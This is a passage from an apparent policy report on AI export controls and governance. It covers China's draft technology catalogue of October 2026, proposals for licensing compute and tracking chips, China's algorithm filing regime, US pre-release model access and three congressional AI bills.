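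Other suppliers quickly took advantage. The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these releases as responses to American policy. But Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so the directive can explain the timing and the advertising but not why Z.ai built the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models. These models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Nearly all of that growth came before the directive, and price probably contributed more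 to it than the directive did.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers now look for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many have switched. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and later kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although it had been allied with Washington for decades. A government that wants its own frontier model faces a harder task, because the cost of training the best models has been doubling or tripling every year. Most allies will probably complain, hedge with models they can download, and keep buying American ones.

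### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft adds 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

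Two of the AI entries deal with the danger that Washington cited in June. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

The entries on large models depend partly on data. China would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law, and restrict those trained on "important data", the category below. A model's core technology also becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three further tests, which 荣 sets out:

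- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The second and third tests matter because the first would miss many Chinese models. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for each token would pass 10^26 operations after a little over 8 trillion tokens. But many Chinese models save computing power by using only a small part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. American chip controls gave Chinese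 developers a strong reason to save computing power in this way.

荣 names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls short at 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. 荣 does not name any model that the draft would cover because of its training operations.

The ranking test is the oddest of the three as a safety measure. A model ranked tenth in October can be fifteenth by January because other companies have released better ones, though it is just as dangerous as before. The test makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead, which is the aim Jake Sullivan set out for American chips in a 2022 speech. The test also makes the control depend on which league table is used, because developers rank higher on some than on others.

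For agents, the draft measures performance instead of size. It would restrict an agent technology that does any one of the following:

- planning: divides a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the division and 90% success on the steps
- teamwork: runs at least 60 cooperating agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent would take, with 85% consistency
- use of tools: chooses among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeeds 90% of the time when it combines three or more

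A further set of conditions applies to fast decision-making, and here a system must meet all of them. It must plan 20 steps ahead or coordinate ten agents, react within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat more than 90% of humans in standard strategy games. 荣 connects these conditions with military uses, but points out that they could also cover the decision engines in Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing systems. The games themselves could still be exported, but exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be banned.

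China's proposed AI export controls give companies numbers they can check. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that Chinese AI companies expanding overseas will face more clearly defined restrictions than before. The numbers are still open to dispute, because an agent that can plan a holiday in 20 steps may fail at a 20-step accounting task, so the result depends on who picks the task.

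### What the draft leaves free

The exemptions are broad. Foreign customers can still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and can run lightweight versions on their own devices. The catalogue also excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption covers Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

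Companies would need a licence to sell or license restricted technology to foreigners, to let foreigners take control of a company that owns it, or to install an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad. The open-source exemption applies only to technology that is already public, so a developer may need approval before publishing the weights of a powerful new model.

That could matter a great deal outside China. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen, and many companies treat Chinese open weights as insurance against an American cutoff. Beijing can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it could hold back the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on this insurance are exposed if China's calculations change. If new releases do need approval, officials would have a routine way to withhold them,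 and could do so without any announcement by delaying a licence.

Although the catalogue is not yet final, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. MOFCOM thereby learns which foreign buyers want which Chinese AI technology, though registration is not permission to export. As with the American licences for Nvidia's H200, the government learns who depends on the goods before it has decided how to use the control.

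### Was the draft a copy?

MOFCOM described the revision as routine. It has changed the catalogue several times since 2001, removing items as well as adding them, and it said the draft is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministries cited the danger of "misuse and abuse" as a reason. MOFCOM also said that it had drawn on international practice. Cui Fan, the Beijing trade economist, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all regularly manage technology exports.

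This is true of technology exports in general, but it doesn't explain why China set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth as much. California and South Korea use 10^26, but for safety duties rather than export controls. The only earlier export control at 10^26 was the American Diffusion Rule, which MOFCOM had opposed and Washington had already abandoned. Chinese drafters could have chosen a different power of ten, or no number at all, and it is very unlikely that they would have chosen 10^26 without the American example.

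The overlap with the Diffusion Rule goes a little further, since both would control closed models above the threshold and exempt published weights. But a government that wants its companies to win foreign users might well choose that exemption independently, so it is weaker evidence of copying than the shared threshold.

Of the four routes by which policies spread, emulation fits the threshold best. The drafters could not have learned from the Diffusion Rule's success, because it never had any. They did appeal to international practice, and they have had little use for the borrowed threshold so far. Chinese developers may get more computing power, which would make it useful later.

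Most of the rest has Chinese origins. MOFCOM's July 2025 notice on an earlier revision shows that the catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and its rules on technology trade, not on the Export Control Law, which uses American concepts. China controls dual-use technologies separately, under its export control system. It can therefore use the catalogue to protect an industry without making any claim about weapons. Cui said openly that the catalogue safeguards China's economic rights and keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technologies. The 12 solar entries are consistent with this, because China leads the world in solar manufacturing and its main risk there is losing that lead.

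China had also used the catalogue to control AI before the United States controlled any model. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the ministries added 23 restricted technologies to the catalogue, including one for sending people personalised information based on data analysis. The entry described TikTok's recommendation algorithm well without naming the app. Cui told Xinhua the next day that ByteDance should study the new catalogue and consider whether to suspend its sale talks.

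That entry was a response to a forced sale and was not modeled on any American rule. ByteDance ultimately kept the algorithm. Chinese officials may have been preparing the 2020 revision for some time, since the catalogue was twelve years out of date, but they surely timed its publication deliberately. They also learned from the episode that a general technology entry could decide a single deal.

The Manus affair is the most likely reason the draft covers agents and changes of ownership. 荣 argues that it pushed the revision forward. The authorities had to undo a purchase in that case. With a catalogue entry, the founders would have known beforehand that they needed a licence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* supports this explanation, reporting that earlier talks between officials and industry also covered closer oversight of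 foreign purchases of companies that develop agents.

Chinese officials also knew about the American directive of June. On 6 July the Shenzhen trade bulletin summarised the directive's reversal and listed Anthropic's three commitments. The directive may have made a control on models seem more normal, but China's draft did not copy it. The United States had treated remote access as an export, while China explicitly exempted it four months later. Chinese developers were by then marketing themselves as suppliers whose service nobody would switch off, and copying the American rule would have ruined that argument.

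These exemptions also mean that preventing misuse can explain only part of the draft. A criminal abroad can log in to a Chinese model or download one and use it to write malicious code. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities do address misuse, but the large-model tests mostly stop foreign companies from acquiring unpublished technology. 荣 also describes the control list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations on AI. This is one journalist's reading, not official policy, but the 2020 catalogue had already been useful in a negotiation.

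### What 10^26 measures now

The American drafters of 2023 had used computing power as a stand-in for capability. This stand-in gets worse as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same result. If the number needed falls by two thirds every year, then after three years a model that once took 10^26 operations can be matched with one twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would not cover the new model.

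Outsiders can only estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model, so officials will depend heavily on the developer's own count to determine whether the model has passed the 10^26 threshold.

The original executive order made the threshold temporary and told the Commerce Department to revise it, and California requires a yearly review. China's ministries can amend their catalogue whenever they like, and have done so more often since 2020, but their draft includes the threshold as one of many technical parameters. The draft uses the number to help decide which technology a company may sell. It is poorly suited to that purpose because it began in the American order as a provisional guess about future danger, meant to determine when the government should start asking questions.

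The parameter and ranking tests will catch some of the models that the count of operations misses. The ranking test cannot go out of date, because there will always be ten leading models. While the count of operations is likely to catch less over time, the agent tests are likely to catch more. As ordinary office software becomes able to plan 20 steps and choose among 200 tools, more harmless products will need a licence. 荣 already expects that agents for everyday work from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could fall within the limits if their makers install them on servers abroad.

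## Would compute licensing be copied?

A government mostly has to take the developer's word for how many operations went into training a model. Chips are easier to track because factories have to make them and data centres have to power and cool them. Several proposals for safer AI therefore start with the hardware. Compute licensing would require government permission to buy, run or rent large amounts of AI computing power. Related proposals would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, have chips report their location, or let someone limit a chip remotely.

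### The case for controlling compute

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium. They expect capable AI to help terrorists make biological weapons and attack infrastructure, and think even rival states share an interest in preventing this. They want governments to reliably track high-end chips and stop smugglers from supplying "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

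In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) is more concerned with large developers. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, when someone may already have stolen it. Belfield wants regulators to assess the largest training runs in advance and eventually to require approval for them, as they do for rocket launches. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for such a run.

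Belfield thinks compute licensing is practical because so few companies are involved. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each dual-use item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration helps a safety regulator, but it also makes compute licensing more tempting to repurpose for coercion than the Australia Group's lists were.

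In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute that danger grows with computing power. Ukraine's army uses small models on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, so licensing large clusters would not affect these models. They also argue that Washington never defined the harm its compute limits were supposed to prevent, so officials could renegotiate the limits for commercial or diplomatic reasons. The objection about small models is strong for battlefield targeting but weaker for the most capable general models, which still need large clusters. The objection about undefined harm applies to both.

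### Who controls the supply of chips

| Stage | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei and others sell mainly at home |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens (Germany) | Weak at the most advanced level |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC, some years behind |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | Behind |
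| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam, KLA (United States) | Strongest in older processes |
| Raw materials | China, for gallium, germanium and processed rare earths | Dominant |

No single state controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States leads in design and uses its foreign direct product rule to reach factories abroad, but only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills now before Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of advanced machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Washington would be using its position to extract a policy change from the Netherlands and Japan,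 although the change would at least relate to the stated danger.

China could not easily stop the production of AI chips by withholding one material. The chips are mainly silicon, and chipmakers can buy silicon of the necessary purity from other countries. Gallium and germanium go mostly into other products, such as radar and fibre optics. China's power comes from the many other industries that need its materials, as its rare-earth licences showed in 2025.

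### Licences to buy chips

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect BIS to refuse their applications.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each had a national ceiling on computing power through 2027.

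BIS set the ceiling at 790 million points of "total processing performance", its measure of how much work a chip can do. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 points, so a country could import some 50,000 of them. In 2024, xAI was running twice that number at one site in Memphis. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the ceiling, and some companies could get separate allowances. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

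A country in that group could double its ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Better export controls would make smuggling harder, but from the start the rule also included a concession on clean energy, which is unrelated to smuggling.

Importing states mostly asked for better treatment. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission replied that the whole union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also objected. None of these governments responded with its own chip controls, and few had anything comparable to withhold.

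The United Arab Emirates got further by bargaining. In May 2025, the same week that BIS announced it would rescind the rule, the Emirates agreed a deal with President Trump for access to advanced chips. They promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those they built at home. That promise would not prevent chips from being smuggled out of Abu Dhabi. Gupta and Reddie note that the Commerce Department justified the rescission by citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy, and did not discuss the weaponisation risks the rule was supposed to address.

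BIS brought back part of the system on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Purchases by companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS can supervise those companies more easily, but the exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury secretary has also led trade talks with Beijing, so the Treasury was handling both the control and the negotiations.

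Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the Senate Banking chair, Tim Scott, backed adding the three chip bills to the annual defence bill, an endorsement that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls significant. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Beijing had denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

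Chip licences depend on American designs and Taiwanese factories, and China has no equivalent. China could require licences for Huawei's AI chips at any time, but few foreign buyers need those chips, and the requirement would drive away customers Huawei wants. A hostile operator of the American system could decide which countries may build large data centres and charge them for permission. It would also learn each buyer's plans from the applications.

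### Licences to train a model

To license the training of large models, a government needs only authority over the developer, not a foreign chokepoint. China has that authority over DeepSeek, as the United States does over OpenAI, so Beijing could copy an American requirement in full. It would gain little leverage over other countries, but an official in either capital could delay a disfavoured company's next model for months while reading its research plans. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, American developers have reason to take that risk seriously.

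Belfield also proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check each country's regulation of AI developers, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each of these chips a unique identity, followed by random audits. As with nuclear inspections, the condition for access is related to the danger. But chip-producing states would still control the supply and could refuse a country the agency had approved. Belfield concedes that the whole scheme becomes much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduce the need for concentrated computing power.

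### Identity checks by cloud providers

A company that cannot import a chip can often rent one in another country. Cloud identity checks would require providers to find out who their large customers are, who owns them and what they intend to do. Proponents call these checks "know your customer" rules, after the equivalent in banking. The Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers in January 2024.

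Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the checks feasible in the near term because providers already keep detailed billing records. In one design, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid this by splitting its work among several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from its power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

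The November rule makes some checks unavoidable. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Sites linked to work as one count together, and the limit still applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. BIS had long held that remote use of software was not an export, so the new rule controls the chips instead of the rental. Existing data centres above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

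Nvidia now demands customer lists from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, before it allocates any hardware to them, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia can hardly refuse, and the American government could probably obtain the lists.

The chokepoint is the cloud market and its chips. American providers lead that market, but Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also run data centres abroad, which gives China similar but smaller leverage. China also has experience with identity checks, because its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires many online services to verify users' real names. A hostile operator could use customer records to find out which foreign ministries and companies rent computing power, then cut off one nationality at a time. Unlike an export ban, this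 would take effect immediately, because customers rent the chips remotely and have none of their own to fall back on.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department a year to do so. Periodic inspections would qualify, as would mechanisms inside the chip, but Rehman points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand.

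The strictest option uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the key and replying from another machine.

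In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, representatives of Nvidia, which is a member of the association, had privately said they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers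 to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This would distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. The identity checks matter too, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

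Location reporting depends on Nvidia's dominance of chip design. Huawei could put the same function in its own chips, but China has far more opportunity to use it in other connected products that foreigners buy in large numbers, such as drones, cars and solar inverters. A hostile operator could use a record of chip locations to find another country's computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend geolocation to keep chips from terrorists. The same paper describes a system of deterrence based on sabotaging rivals' AI projects, with strikes on data centres as the extreme case, though it also recommends building data centres far from cities. A Chinese official reading it would naturally connect the tracking with the sabotage.

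### Chips that can be limited remotely

Some engineers want chips that work only with a valid licence. In one design described by Ansari, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. When it runs out, the chip needs a new licence from whoever controls the signing key. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate supervising processor inside a tamper-proof case.

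Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread enough to matter. By then, the few companies that now dominate chipmaking may have more competitors. Foster nonetheless plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

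Remote limits would give the holder of the signing key continuing power over goods it has already sold. Ordinary export controls let a government block future shipments, but the buyer can keep using what it already has. With remote limits, a hostile operator could threaten to shut down a hospital's computers during a tariff dispute. Any country that makes the hardware can create its own signing key. An importing country could shut out American chips because someone abroad might switch them off, as the FCC did with foreign inverters.

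### The summons over the H20

China could respond to any of these controls by copying it, as it did with the American 50% rule, or by restricting a different input, as it did with rare earths. Its quickest response so far has been a security review of the American chips.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had acted against Micron two years earlier, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Washington had agreed only weeks before to allow sales of the chip again. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

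Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. The regulator produced no technical evidence with its summons. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

Beijing had other motives for its accusation about the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips, but its officials had not invented the underlying worry. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said that the technology for it existed. China therefore reacted to a bill that had not passed and to a function that nobody had shown the H20 to have. This suggests that designers cannot count on a delay between adopting a control and provoking a response.

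Whether Beijing's refusal to buy advanced chips helps safety depends on Washington's goal. The refusal helps limit how many China has, but it also keeps American officials from learning where powerful AI systems are running, because they can track only installed chips.

### Forecasts

The following estimates concern China's response within two years of an American requirement taking effect. The percentages are judgements.

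| Proposal | Forecast | Chance | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to buy chips | New Chinese limits on a different input, such as materials or magnets | 75% | Two years under a Blackwell ban without any new limits of this kind |
| Licences for training runs | An identical copy for Chinese developers | 50% | Chinese companies can still start their largest runs without permission |
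| Cloud identity checks | No Chinese licence rule for American cloud customers | 65% | China requires its cloud companies to get permission to serve large American customers |
| Location reporting | A security review that keeps the chips out of sensitive Chinese networks | 80% | Regulators let operators of critical infrastructure install chips with reporting switched on |
| Remote limits | A Chinese ban on the chips in government and critical systems | 95% | Beijing accepts them, perhaps with a jointly held key |

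The forecast for chip purchases could change if Huawei becomes a major exporter. If data centres in the Gulf or South-East Asia came to depend on its chips, an identical Chinese licence would give Beijing leverage over them, and Beijing would have much less reason to rely on minerals. A large foreign order for Huawei's chips would be an early sign.

Whether training licences would be copied is the hardest to predict. China's officials like to approve things in advance, but they also want their developers to catch up, and slow permits would delay that. Cloud controls are less likely to spread soon, because China's draft catalogue of October 2026 does not restrict remote access to its models.

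American allies would probably also resist remote limits. There is perhaps an even chance that at least one would keep such chips out of its government systems within the same two years. European politicians already complained of a "kill switch" over the Anthropic directive of June 2026, even though it did not touch any machines in Europe.

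## Would model registries and pre-release testing be copied?

Remote limits on chips would take years of engineering, but a government can start a model registry with a form and an office to receive it. China already has a registry, in which companies have had to file recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and generative AI services since August 2023. If registries are copied, Western governments may therefore be the ones copying China.

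### What China's filings demand

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as those behind news feeds and video apps. A company tells the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about its business, the staff responsible, what the algorithm does, and its arrangements for security, monitoring and emergencies. The process usually takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*

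A chatbot needs a second filing for its generative model, which Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes as part of a "dual filing" process. The provider assesses its own model and submits the report, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, lists what the provider needs for the tests:

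- at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks
- at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse
- at least 500 prompts that it should answer

The third set stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might prefer its model not to answer. When tested on a sample of prompts, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

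Western regulators would recognize some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", ranging from subversion of the state to pornography. Providers keep a library of banned keywords, with at least 200 entries for each risk in that group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, was stricter. It would have required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch and guarantee that its training data was "true and accurate". After objections from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and government research institutes, the final version required the assessment only for services that could sway public opinion. It also exempted services not offered to the public in China, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in its comparison of the two texts, so a Chinese company can sell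 a model abroad without this filing.

By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed filing in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Four months later the total had risen by about 48 a month to 988, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Another 598 apps that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

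### How Chinese officials refuse

Under the algorithm rules, a company files within ten working days of starting its service, and the regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete filing. The rules let officials refuse a filing only if something is missing. But Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that officials began to treat registration more like a licence by withholding their acceptance. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor quoted in the same article, reports that many AI firms now register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence.

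Both may be right about different companies. A shop that adds a chatbot that has already been filed to its app can register locally, while the developer of a new model faces a fuller review. Developers usually consult their provincial CAC office informally before applying, though no regulation requires it. Officials can then discourage an application without recording a refusal.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others, often with questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company said it failed its first test for unclear reasons, asked competitors what to change, and passed months later. A company that doesn't know why it failed has good reason to censor more than the written rules require.

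According to Chambers and Partners, the CAC can take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, and app stores must check compliance before they list an AI product. Providers must also display their filing numbers. These requirements let officials enforce the registry without inspecting every company.

Beijing uses the filings to control content at home, and some of the effect reaches users abroad. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown even when foreigners run them on their own computers. There is much less evidence that Beijing has used the filings to bargain with other governments.

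### American access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, notes that the order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The earlier draft had a 90-day window. Most critics feared delay in the race with China, but some feared that a voluntary review would become a mandatory licence.

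Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an export directive to cut off two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, thought this might preview how the administration would regulate AI. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" when it confirmed its limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

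There are no public criteria for passing. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's framework voluntary "in name only". According to the same paper, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

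The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes President Trump, but people who want more AI regulation make the same complaint. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal oversight from the advocacy group ARI, says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

A developer that expects an export directive if it refuses the government's request will treat that request much like a licence requirement. Just Security makes the best case against calling this a licence. It argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to make approval compulsory, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. That is probably right as law, but a court can step in only if a company is willing to sue and there is a government decision to review, and OpenAI had agreed to its limited release.

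Early access has a reasonable safety purpose, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is less dangerous to release publicly once defenders have used it to fix their systems. The same order set up a clearing house for sharing such flaws. The safety purpose supports a month's head start but does not explain why the criteria should be secret.

Washington seems to have developed the idea of pre-release review independently of Beijing. Supporters and opponents often compared it with British practice, which some of them misunderstood. The New York Times had described a British system of review and approval, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, pointed out that British testing was voluntary. The Americans were also worried mainly about hacking, while China's filings are mostly about what a model tells the public.

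### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace the informal system with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government stop dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
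| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks the model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Duty before release | Disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Testing against federal safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Refusal of approval | Emergency orders, then blocking of unsafe releases |

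The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a plain registry, though it would register developers more than models. The July version, which Congresswoman Trahan has since revised, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to join a public register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Every developer of a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, but could redact trade secrets and security details.

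The regulator could raise the July bill's thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent officials from gradually extending the duties to smaller companies, but it would also prevent them from lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the administration's current approach. A statute would at least give developers a decision they could challenge.

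The SAFE AI Act began as an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" at serious and immediate danger. The discussion draft goes further and would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. This power would address the danger of AI systems improving themselves faster than people can check them, but it would also let officials decide how fast one company may advance while its competitors catch up.

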